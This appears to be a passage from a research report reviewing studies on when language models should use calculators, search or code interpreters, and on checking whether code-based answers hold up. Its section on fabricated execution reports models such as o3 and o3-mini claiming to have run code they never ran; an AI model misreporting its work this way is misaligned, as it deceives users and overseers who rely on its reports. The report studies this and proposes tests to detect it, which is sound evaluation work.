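Wu and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and six open models with between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters. None had a code interpreter. The models could use web search on three tasks: describing named things such as people and companies, answering factual questions taken from ChatGPT conversations, and answering short trivia questions. On the other three tasks, they could use a calculator. The calculator tasks are the closest to writing code, because the model has to turn a problem into an exact expression. But a calculator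 can't loop, try out cases or read a file, so these results cover only the simplest use of code.

The table shows the calculator results for three of the models. GSM-Hard is the large-number version of the school word problems from *PAL*. The products are of several numbers with up to four digits each, and the squares are of numbers with 4 to 40 digits.

| Task | Model | No tool | Always | Model decides | Tasks with a call |
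| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-5.5 | 72% | 75% | 73% | 29% |
| GSM-Hard | GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 64% | 65% | 31% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Products | GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Products | GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Products | Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Squares | GPT-5.5 | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Squares | GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
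| Squares | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 called the calculator on about 660 of the 1,000 products, though it got only about ten wrong without it. At most 2% of those calls can have rescued an answer. They did no visible harm either, and the calculator was free. GPT-5.5 also called it for every square, though it needed it for only 19%. (Wu and colleagues list a 100% call rate for perfect choice on the squares as well, which doesn't fit the 81% that GPT-5.5 got right alone.)

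On GSM-Hard, GPT-5.5 would have scored 76% if it had used the calculator exactly when it helped, which was on about 4% of problems. Instead, the model used the calculator on 29% of problems and scored 73%. Most of its mistakes were on problems it got wrong with or without the calculator, which can't help when the model chooses the wrong calculation.

Llama failed in a different way. On GSM-Hard, using the calculator corrected 10 of its wrong answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong, so the model evidently couldn't operate the tool or use its output. Better judgment about when to call the tool would only reduce the number of errors such a model introduces by using it.

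Wu and colleagues also asked the models, in separate runs, whether they needed help with each task. GPT-5.5 rarely said it needed help on GSM-Hard, but it sometimes called the calculator on problems where it had said it didn't. Many of its calculator calls on the products, and some of its web searches, were also for tasks where it had reported no need for help. Its reports and calls may be consistent, since a model that can solve a problem alone might still use a tool to be safe. The models' answers also changed with the wording of the question. A developer who wants to know when a model will call a tool should therefore look at its calls rather than its statements about what it needs.

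The models' activations (the numbers they compute internally) may be more informative. For most of the open models, a small classifier that used the activations predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did.

With web search, the errors were often missed calls rather than unnecessary ones. GPT-OSS-120B, using the search engine Perplexity, searched for only 79 (46%) of the 173 names where searching would have improved its description. It also searched for 65 of the other 327 names, so 55% of its searches helped. The model in the worked example catches far more of the useful cases but wastes far more calls.

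Search can also make answers worse, which a calculator usually doesn't. Asked about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour accurately. After a search returned pages about football clubs, it wrote about Coventry City and a women's team in New Jersey, and its accuracy score fell from 1 to 0.58. GPT-5.5's score on the trivia questions dropped from 65% to 57% when it had to search. On the products and squares, the calculator almost never turned a right answer into a wrong one for the models that could operate it. The finding that unnecessary calls lower accuracy is therefore mostly about search and may not apply equally to short programs.

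The gap between the models' choices and perfect choice probably includes some luck too. On the descriptions, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with it and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Perfect choice, which means taking the better of the two results after the fact, would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 ran with randomness switched on, and language models did the scoring, so some of that 0.09 gap would likely disappear in a repeat.

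### What the choice looked like in 2024

Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, studied code directly. They compared seven ways of prompting or equipping a model on 14 tasks. They used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, although they gave OpenAI's o1-preview only five of the tasks. No method was best on every task for any of the models. These are some of the success rates for GPT-4o:

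| Task | Told to use text | Told to use code | Code interpreter, model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 38% | 100% | 84% |
| Letters in words | 71% | 100% | 89% |
| GSM-Hard | 80% | 82% | 79% |
| Logical deduction | 91% | 79% | 82% |
| Date understanding | 88% | 64% | 76% |
| Game of 24 | 23% | 5% | 18% |

The Game of 24 asks for an equation that combines a set of numbers to make 24. A program can try every combination, so a 5% success rate is surprisingly low. The models often wrote programs that didn't search. Given 1, 4, 6 and 12, GPT-4o-mini guessed an expression, used Python to check it, found it was wrong and guessed again. GPT-3.5 instead wrote a loop over the orderings and operations and found the answer. When Chen and colleagues added a standard prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, to the question, GPT-4o's success rate rose to 88%. How much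 code helped on this task therefore depended almost entirely on which program the prompt happened to produce.

Code also did worse than text for other reasons. On a task about lifting boxes with robots, GPT-4o scored 57% in text and 30% in code, and one of its programs never finished running. Chen and colleagues suggest that the strict format of code left less room for reasoning on date questions. Their "use code" condition was also harsh by today's standards, because it ran the program once and took the output as the answer. A model with a code interpreter can read an error message and try again. When they allowed a second attempt, the methods that relied on code improved for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-3.5.

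With a code interpreter, GPT-4o correctly multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, but for numbers in between it often stayed with text and made mistakes. Surprisingly, the weaker models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 did better, switching to code sooner and getting every multiplication right. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in GPT-4o, but the experiment shows only that it wrote code too rarely, not why.

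Models have improved a lot since then, most of all in arithmetic. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave models 220 problems to solve without tools: sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All of their errors were on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. These models would not need code for the medium-sized multiplications that GPT-4o got wrong in text.

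That holds only if the model has room to write out its working. The models in Mohsenvand's test could use up to 32,768 tokens per problem. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way. The same model can therefore need code when it answers immediately but not when it reasons first. A company that changes this setting should measure again whether the model needs code.

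The typical mistake also seems to have shifted from using tools too little to using them too much. GPT-4o wrote code too rarely on multiplications that it couldn't do reliably in text, while GPT-5.5 called a calculator for hundreds of multiplications that it could do without one. The comparison is loose because the tools differ, but *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* found the same overuse with Python on school-level problems.

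### Which tasks benefit from code

The evidence that code helps is strongest for problems where a program can try many possibilities. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 329 problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The models had to give a valid arrangement or correctly state that none exists. Access to Python raised GPT-5.5's score from 66.9% to 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 42.6% to 77.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. Sonnet ran without extended reasoning, which probably explains much of its low score without Python.

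Each figure comes from a single run per problem, with a standard error of at most 2.8 points, so gains this large aren't chance. Pati and colleagues kept only problems that at least one frontier model had failed, which makes the need for code look greater than on an unfiltered set. The benefit also depended on allowing several rounds of tool use. Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four would have lowered some models' scores by up to 37 points. Not every model gained. On an easier set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell from 82.7% to 71.8% with Python available.

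*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the benefit comes from writing code or from running it. Six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were given 40 kinds of algorithmic task, such as sorting and finding routes through networks. Their accuracy was 17.2% when they reasoned in prose, 17.4% when they wrote a program and worked out its output themselves, and 48.8% when Python ran the same program. The advantage of running the code grew as the tasks got harder. In 33.1% of cases only Python's output was right, while in 1.6% only the model's simulation was. On tasks like these, writing code without running it is about as accurate as reasoning in prose. The models were small or fairly old, so the size of the gap may be different for current ones.

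**Exact arithmetic.** Code gives exact results on arithmetic of any length, but current models need it only for very long numbers or when they can't reason first. They can easily answer the opening growth-rate question in text. Code can still be worth using there if it takes less compute than written working, or if the user wants a calculation they can inspect.

Code helps less with mathematical problems, where the hard part is usually finding the right method. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without tools and found that code brought little or no gain on average across three sets of mathematics problems. With code, GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.4% to 60.0% on 500 olympiad-level problems, while GPT-5's barely changed. Search raised accuracy on short factual questions by 26 points on average, so the weak results for code are not evidence against tools in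 general.

The gains may be small partly because many calls only repeat work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking running Python to confirm a solution it had already reached. Such a check improves the score only when the solution was wrong and the model then corrects it.

Li and colleagues and Pati and colleagues both compared giving the model no tool with letting it decide whether to use Python. Neither group included a condition in which the model had to use code. Their results show the net effect of offering Python, but when a model does worse with it, we can't tell whether the model ran Python at the wrong times or wrote bad programs.

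**Counting.** GPT-4o's accuracy at counting letters rose from 71% to 100% with code, which is good evidence that code helped in 2024. A model receives a word as tokens rather than separate letters, so counting the letters in text is awkward, while a program counts them exactly. Newer models may no longer need code for single words. Code is still the safer choice for counting characters or repeated terms in a long document, but this is a judgement based on how programs work, not a measured result for current models.

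**Large tables** are probably the most important case for the finance company, but none of these studies tests them. The argument for code is strong, because adding up 5,000 invoices in text means copying every figure correctly as well as adding it, and even the best models in Mohsenvand's test made mistakes on very long sums. If a spreadsheet is too big for the model's input, or the model can open it only through the interpreter, the task requires code. But code brings its own errors, such as including a row of subtotals in the sum, so the company should run the three conditions on its own spreadsheets before assuming that code helps.

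The evidence on date reasoning is mixed and old. In 2024, GPT-4o did much better in text than with code, but it had only one attempt at each program. It makes sense to separate calculation from interpretation in date questions. Counting the days between two invoices is an exact calculation, and a standard Python library handles leap years. Code doesn't help with interpreting which date "the Friday after next quarter's close" refers to.

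**Judgement about meaning.** If a manager asks which of ten customer emails sounds angriest, there is nothing for a program to calculate. The model could write one that searches for words like "unacceptable", but it would miss sarcasm and politely worded anger. Chen and colleagues chose only tasks that code can solve, so their results don't test this directly. The nearest evidence is GPT-4o's drop from 91% to 79% on logical deduction, where the model had to turn a written description into a program. Code could still help with the parts of a mixed task that don't depend on meaning, such as counting the angry emails by month once the model has labelled them.

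## Checking that the code ran and supports the answer

The comparisons so far need an answer key. A manager who asks about this month's invoices has only the model's answer and perhaps the program behind it. Suppose she asks whether payment reminders work, and the model replies that they do, because customers who got one paid six days sooner on average. That answer could fail in four different ways:

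- **The code has a bug.** It reads 03/04/2026 as 4 March, but the company writes the day first.
- **The code runs but answers a different question.** It averages only the invoices that customers have paid, so everyone who still owes money drops out.
- **The output is weaker evidence than the model says.** The six-day gap is real, but staff send most reminders to regular customers, who pay sooner anyway.
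- **The code never ran.** The model made up the six days and says it calculated them. This is fabricated execution.

An execution log can expose the made-up figure, but in the other cases it will show a program that ran without errors and printed a believable number.

### Programs that run and give wrong answers

Crashes cause relatively little trouble, because the interpreter returns an error message and the model can try again. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026) tested nine coding agents on turning clinical trial documents into structured data. Execution problems accounted for at most 3.6% of the failing runs on any task. The agents almost always delivered a usable file, but with mistakes in its content. On the tables that schedule trial activities, 58.9% of the failing runs had errors in the table's structure. Most often, marks were in the wrong cells, which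 can happen when an agent misreads one merged cell and shifts every later mark on the page.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) is closer to the finance company's situation. It tested three agents on 104 questions, each of which required data from more than one database. GPT-5.5 did best, with 57% of its answers correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worst, with 48%. In 57% of the wrong answers, the agent had a sound plan and the right data but implemented the plan badly. For example, a search pattern meant to find a book's publication year matched part of its ISBN. In another 31%, the plan could never have produced the right answer. One program averaged the books' average ratings within a decade instead of the individual ratings.

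That split between bad code and bad plans is uncertain. GPT-5 assigned the causes, and when GPT-5.4 labelled the same runs, the shares were 44% and 42%. A human reviewer fully agreed with GPT-5 on 20 of 30 runs. It's often hard to tell the two causes apart from the code alone. For example, a line that leaves out unpaid invoices could be a coding slip, or the model could have misunderstood the question. But GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 both blamed bad code or a bad plan for well over 80% of the wrong answers, and picking the wrong data for only 11% to 13%.

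Agents can also assume they have finished a task because their code ran without errors. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), which tested a coding agent on business software, lists "code-level success mistaken for task-level success" as one of four types of failure. The agent handled simple jobs well, such as creating orders and invoices, but failures appeared when tasks had complicated constraints.

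### A search that stops too soon

Take the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A model could test it with a very short program:

```
from sympy import isprime
print(all(isprime(n*n + n + 41) for n in range(40)))
```

This prints `True`. The program has no bug, and the formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39. But at n = 40 it gives 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41², so changing `range(40)` to `range(41)` makes the program print `False`. The first run proves the claim only for the 40 values it tested, and the model would be wrong to conclude from it that the formula always gives a prime.

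A search can prove a general claim if it covers every case that could matter. *From Proof to Program* describes a problem on which Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped one step short of such a proof. The problem asks for all sets of six consecutive positive integers in which the product of two of them, plus the product of another two, equals the product of the remaining two. Gemini's script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6, and Gemini wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions."

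They are, but the search alone doesn't show it. If the smallest number is n, the single product can be at most (n + 4)(n + 5), and the sum of the other two products must be at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2). The two sides can be equal only if

```
2n² + 6n + 2  ≤  n² + 9n + 20
```

which rearranges to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can't be more than 6. With that bound, a script that checks n from 1 to 6 is a complete proof.

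A model might make the same mistake with business data by checking the first 1,000 invoices and reporting that the ledger has no duplicates. The fix is simpler here, because the program can check the whole ledger.

### Right answers with thinner reasoning

In *From Proof to Program*, Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tried to measure how often having an interpreter leads models to replace reasoning with computation, which they call "tool-induced myopia". They used GPT-5 to select competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient, then ran seven models on 1,000 of them with and without an interpreter.

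GPT-5 judged the reasoning separately from the answers, using only solutions whose final answers were correct. It compared each model's two solutions to a problem, in random order, and chose the one with fewer errors. It also counted how many steps of a reference solution were missing.

| Model | Correct answers, without → with interpreter | Reference steps missing, without → with | Judge preferred the interpreter solution |
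| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |

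Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3% with the interpreter, mostly because of o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. All seven models also left out more reference steps, and the paper concludes that their reasoning consistently got worse. The judge's preferences don't fully support this, because GPT-5 preferred the solutions written with the interpreter for Claude Opus 4 and, narrowly, for o4-mini. Missing steps are also an imperfect measure, since a valid solution by a different route will lack some of the reference steps.

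Still, some of the examples are convincing. In one problem, a chess piece moves like a king but can't move within its column. It starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board, and the question is how many squares it can visit without repeating any. o4-mini correctly answered 43. To explain why 44 is impossible, it cited a "cut-counting" argument but never gave it, and it mentioned a computer search as a way to find the route.

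The piece can visit at most 43 squares because every move takes it to a neighbouring column, so it alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so it can visit at most 22 in the odd ones. o4-mini's solution alone doesn't show whether a longer route is impossible or just hard to find.

For most models, the reasoning gap grew with the number of tool calls. This doesn't show that the calls caused the gap to grow, because harder problems probably lead to both more calls and more shortcuts. The researchers also read 70 solutions that their measures had marked as especially suspicious, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. Because of that selection, the figure can't be a general rate.

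They tried two remedies, both only on GPT-4.1. The simpler one was to tell the model, in a sentence after each problem, to treat code and its output as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 preferred the resulting solutions to the ordinary interpreter solutions 52.7% of the time. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost back to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without an interpreter.

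The second was direct preference optimization, which Zeng and colleagues used to reduce tool calls. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the extra sentence. To make the rejected ones, the model rewrote passages of the same solutions to rely on the code's output and skip steps. Both versions kept the same answer, so the pairs differed only in reasoning. After training, the judge preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time, and missing steps fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose to 27.6%, but the gain is only six problems in 1,000 and could be chance. A separate model that grades individual steps scored both remedies lower than the untreated version, so the evidence for better reasoning is mixed.

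How much this matters depends on what the user needs. An incomplete derivation is a small problem for a manager who only wants a total, but a serious one for an auditor who has to defend the method.

### Does more checking help?

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, from June 2026, examines what models do when they use an interpreter well. On symbolic reasoning tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 66.5%, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 10.3%. According to another model's labels, Qwen3-8B checked its results in at least 96% of its responses and worked backward from the goal about as often. It dropped a failing approach and tried another in 44% of responses, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama.

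Those three models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that checking made Qwen3-8B better. The paper's training experiment is a stronger test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new versions of training examples to include these habits, along with breaking a problem into smaller goals. After reinforcement learning, average scores on three maths tests changed as follows:

| Model | Ordinary examples | Examples with the added habits |
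| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 65.6% |

Qwen3-8B, the strongest model, got much worse after training on the added examples. The paper suggests that the examples may have disrupted reasoning the model had already learned, partly because it used words such as "wait" and "check" less often afterwards. In the first stage of training, the same kind of examples did help a version of Qwen3-8B that hadn't been through its later training. A developer therefore can't assume that teaching a model to check more will make it more accurate.

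A check can also repeat the original mistake. If the model writes a second program to confirm the average payment time and again leaves out the unpaid invoices, the two results will agree even though both are wrong.

### Keyword rules in place of reading

The last section described sorting angry emails as a task for reading. A model with an interpreter may instead write a program that searches each email for words from a list of angry words. That program will run without errors and label every email.

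Agents seem to use this kind of rule by default. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, all three agents extracted information from text with regular expressions, which are patterns that match sequences of characters. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 called a language model to do it, and only on one dataset. The patterns failed even where the text needed little interpretation. No agent answered any question correctly on a set of patents, where dates took forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". On a cancer dataset, a search for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE". *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* uses the term "lazy heuristics" for failures in which the agent understands the task but implements it wrongly.

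*Semantic Atoms for Scalable Text Analysis in Data Analytics* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three conditions on 40 analysis requests over spreadsheets, most with 200 rows. In the first, every judgement about meaning had to be written as code. In the second, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) chose its own method. The third used the researchers' own system, whose programs can call a language model to label each row.

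| Task | Code only | Claude Code, own choice of method | Language model labels rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying rows | 96.6% | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| Extracting details | 90.6% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| Writing text within set limits | 35.0% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| Ranking by meaning (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Filtering by meaning | 4 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

Each percentage is the share of items (whole results, in the last row) that a judge rated at least as good as a reference output. The reference came from a separate run of the researchers' own system, so the comparison favours the right-hand column. Claude Code doesn't have that advantage, so its lead over the code-only condition is more informative. That lead is large for writing and ranking, where the results depend on finer judgements about each text.

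Code did surprisingly well on classification, where the gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. With only 200 rows, an agent could read much of the table and fit its rules to those texts, and such rules might do much worse on new complaints. The evaluators noted one typical failure, in which word lists mislabelled sarcastic feedback.

Xie and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which the systems sorted 6,628 synthetic messages of business feedback into given categories. Claude Code agreed with the reference labels on 65.8% of messages, and the row-labelling system agreed on 83.7%. The test doesn't show how much of the gap came from keyword rules, because Claude Code was again free to read messages, write rules or do both.

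A better approach is to split the work between the language model and code. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026) recommend leaving judgements about meaning to the model and putting exact rules and arithmetic in ordinary code. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that studies questions such as what makes a counterargument persuasive. Code measures the counterargument's length and counts words, while a language model judges features that rules can't reliably detect, such as whether it cites evidence. Code then runs the statistical tests. If the finance company has the model label its complaints and a program count the labels, staff can check a sample by hand, which is much easier than working out what a list of 80 keywords will miss.

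### Claims to have run code that never ran

Some models, such as Qwen's maths models, write code without an interpreter and predict its output. This is fabricated execution only if the model also claims that the code ran.

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, published the best-known tests in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The version of OpenAI's o3 it tested had no code tool. Transluce collected over 1,000 conversations and found 71 transcripts in which o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop. o3 has no laptop, so those claims were false even where the answer was right. But Transluce was looking for false claims of this kind, so these numbers don't show how often o3 makes them in ordinary use.

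One plausible explanation is that o3's training included a Python tool. A model that learned to write "I ran this" when it had run something might keep writing it after losing the tool. The transcripts can't confirm this.

Halstead and Westover describe a related case with o3-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. They gave the model some code, asked for its result, and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They present the response as an example of a model claiming to have done work it hadn't. They think the model's written reasoning shows deliberate deception, though they also suggest other explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

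Standard tests for made-up facts may not catch false claims about running code. The hallucination tests in OpenAI's system card for o3, SimpleQA and PersonQA, use factual questions and don't cover such claims. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of responses from GPT-5 with reasoning, measured on typical ChatGPT conversations. Those rates include many kinds of false claim, and both models are now old. No one seems to have published a separate rate for how often the models of late 2026 falsely claim to have run code, so the company would have to test for it.

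### Four checks

The first step is to match each claim that code ran to an entry in the execution log. If the model says that it ran a program and then tested it on a second file, the log should have entries for both runs, dated before the claim. The figures in the answer should also match what the programs printed. The chat transcript isn't enough, because some interfaces leave out code that did run. If the log is complete and has no entry for a claimed run, the claim is false.

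The next step is to rerun the saved code on the saved data. This catches figures that the model copied wrongly and results that change from run to run because the program uses random numbers. It won't catch most bugs, since a program that reads 3 April as 4 March will do so every time.

Changing the input is a better way to find bugs, because the tester can choose a change with a known effect. Multiplying both sales figures in the growth question by ten should leave the answer at 11.1%. Adding a $1,000 unpaid invoice should raise the total owed by exactly $1,000. A search should give the same result with a higher limit, and the prime-number program fails this test once its search reaches 40. To test a program that labels complaints, the tester can replace "this is unacceptable" with the sarcastic "I do so enjoy waiting six weeks for a refund" and see whether the label changes.

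The tester can also plant an error in the data and see whether the model notices it. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* reports a similar test on a dataset with a corrupted column linking two tables. When the prompt included a warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 53.5 tool calls per attempt as it worked through the rows. Without the warning, it made 39.4, never found the corruption and gave the wrong answer.

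Finally, evaluators can remove the interpreter and run the same tasks again. Any claim to have run code is then false, so fabrications are easy to count. The model should either work the answer out in text or say that it can't run programs. Testing with an interpreter that stops responding halfway through a task is also useful, because a real product is more likely to fail that way than to lose the tool completely.

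Suppose the company does 300 independent runs without an interpreter and finds no fabrications. That doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of getting 300 clean runs would be

```
0.99^300 ≈ 0.049
```

or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 1%, which would mean as many as 100 false claims in 10,000 such requests. Asking 30 questions ten times each would be weaker evidence, because repeats of a question tend to give similar results. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 independent runs without a single fabrication.

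## Testing the habit across domains, wording and tools

So far, all the finance company's results come from one set of tasks and one set-up. The company doesn't know which results would still hold if its lawyers started using the assistant next year or the vendor replaced the model.

### Gains and losses in six domains

Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments included the script about medieval history, gave seven models from 2025 six kinds of task outside programming. They compared the models' scores when they could only generate text with their scores when they could use the three-tool computer described earlier, which had Python, a few scientific libraries and an internet connection. The table shows the change in each score with the computer, in percentage points.

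| Domain | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | MiniMax-M2 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | +6.6 | +10.1 | +7.9 | +5.0 | +4.2 | +15.5 | −13.5 |
| Physics | +5.8 | +4.8 | +7.6 | +5.5 | +1.7 | +5.0 | +2.7 |
| Chemistry | +1.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +14.4 | +3.2 | +5.3 | −7.1 |
| Biomedicine | +1.0 | −6.8 | +2.8 | +2.0 | −5.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 |
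| Long documents | +1.3 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +6.2 | +1.5 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Following instructions | +12.7 | +7.0 | +14.4 | −11.7 | +3.7 | +5.6 | −4.7 |

Only Claude and DeepSeek gained in all six domains, so the table doesn't support Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that strong models, meaning all of these except Qwen3-4B, gain consistently in every domain. In biomedicine, the six strong models lost 0.4 points on average. GPT-5's score there fell from 55.8% to 49.0% on 500 questions, and MiniMax's score for following instructions fell from 73.0% to 61.3% on 300. Drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance, though gains of half a point easily could be.

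The mathematics results are more convincing, although they come from only 30 AIME problems, which each model tried 16 times. GPT-5's score rose from 87.8% to 97.9%. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports a steep fall for GPT-5.2 on AIME problems, and this contrast is another reason to suspect a fault in its set-up.

The system prompt may explain some of the losses. It requires code ("MUST write code to a file and execute it") and forbids programs that simply contain the answer. These rules suit equations, but the biomedicine test consists of multiple-choice medical questions, which often leave a program little to calculate. GPT-5 may have done worse because it had to turn medical knowledge into code. This is a guess, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral prompt. The prompt also makes the study closer to an "always use code" condition than to a test of unprompted code use.

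Cheng and colleagues also counted what the strong models did on each turn (one tool call and its result). The models ran computations on 43.4% of turns in mathematics, and they fetched external resources, such as software packages, on 18.4% of turns in chemistry. The medieval-history script, which combined sentence templates about politics, religion and law, is an example of computation outside mathematics.

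Cheng and colleagues got these shares by searching the models' code for patterns. They counted numerical solvers, loops of more than 100 steps and functions that list combinations as computation. The four-line growth-rate program at the start of this report wouldn't count because it matches none of these patterns, but a loop that only waits for a download could. The 43.4% therefore isn't the rate at which the models used code, and it probably misses a lot of simple arithmetic.

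### Training in the sandbox

Cheng and colleagues then trained two of the models by reinforcement learning on tasks unrelated to programming. The models had to answer questions about material such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news, which they had to find in files on the computer. The reward depended on the final answer.

Qwen3-4B's mathematics score with the computer rose from 32.5% to 53.3% after it trained on these tasks with a computer and had to look for the texts itself. The score reached only 37.7% when the model trained with a computer but had the texts in the prompt, and 33.1% when it trained without a computer. Having to look for the texts seems to have taught the model something that also helped it with mathematics.

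The share of Qwen3-4B's turns with computation also rose, from 2.9% to 7.2%, which Cheng and colleagues describe as increased use of the computer. But the average attempt shrank from 23.7 turns to 7.0. Multiplying the share by the number of turns gives roughly 0.7 computation turns per task before training and 0.5 after. The training seems mostly to have removed turns that accomplished nothing. For Qwen3-Coder, which already used the computer well, the share rose only from 11.1% to 11.9%. Because the share of turns can rise while the amount of code per task falls, the company should count tasks rather than turns.

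### Eight things to vary

A company should also vary the set-up, one feature at a time, using the same tasks and the measuring procedure described earlier.

| What changes | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "What was annual growth?" becomes "How fast did sales grow each year?" |
| Language | The same question in Spanish |
| File or pasted data | Forty invoices in the message, then in a spreadsheet |
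| Tool name and description | `run_python` becomes `execute_python` |
| Competing tools | A database query tool joins the interpreter |
| Harness | The vendor's app, then the company's own software |
| Reasoning effort | Low, then high |
| Model version | The current model, then its successor |

Each change needs to be compared with an unchanged rerun, because some results will differ even if nothing changes. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, swapping the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run unchanged.

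They also tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on tasks closer to office work. On 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks, six runs across the three harnesses all scored between 87.0% and 88.8%. On 150 data-analysis tasks, the six runs ranged from 71.3% to 76.0%, but two runs in the same harness scored 72.0% and 76.0%. Running each harness only once might therefore have made one look better than the others because of variation between runs.

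Some harness effects were real, however. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on a larger set of programming tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses', apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit the output limit. The harness also changed the cost, by under 10% for some models and by three to four times for another. Liu and Han didn't measure how often the models chose code over prose, but the company can use the same control for its code-use rate.

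Without that control, disagreement between harnesses is hard to interpret. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compares Qwen in two harnesses on 570 cases, with three runs of each. The majority result differed on 134 cases, of which 75 succeeded only in Qwen's own harness and 59 only in the other. The averages are close because most of these differences cancel out, and some of the differences are probably due to chance.

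*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) gives a reason to check how the harness reports failures. Models started almost all repairs themselves, so the result often depended on whether the harness returned a failure in a form the model could use. A harness that replaces Python's error message with "tool failed" could make a model look bad at fixing code. Familiarity with the tools may matter too. Willison suggested in July 2026 that Claude may misuse other harnesses' custom file-editing tools because it was trained with its vendor's own.

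### Wording, language and files

A proper paraphrase changes the words and keeps the request. *KairosAgent* (2026), which describes a forecasting system, reports that rewording the system prompt's policy on tool use moved accuracy by at most 1.95 points in three domains, in no consistent direction. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test, Qwen2.5-72B almost stopped calling tools when told to give only the answer. That instruction asks for a different kind of response, so the two results don't conflict. The company should test both kinds of change and report them separately.

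*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to paraphrase as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. The company also needs to measure the change in how often the model uses code, because a model could stop using code on half of its tasks and still answer most of them correctly.

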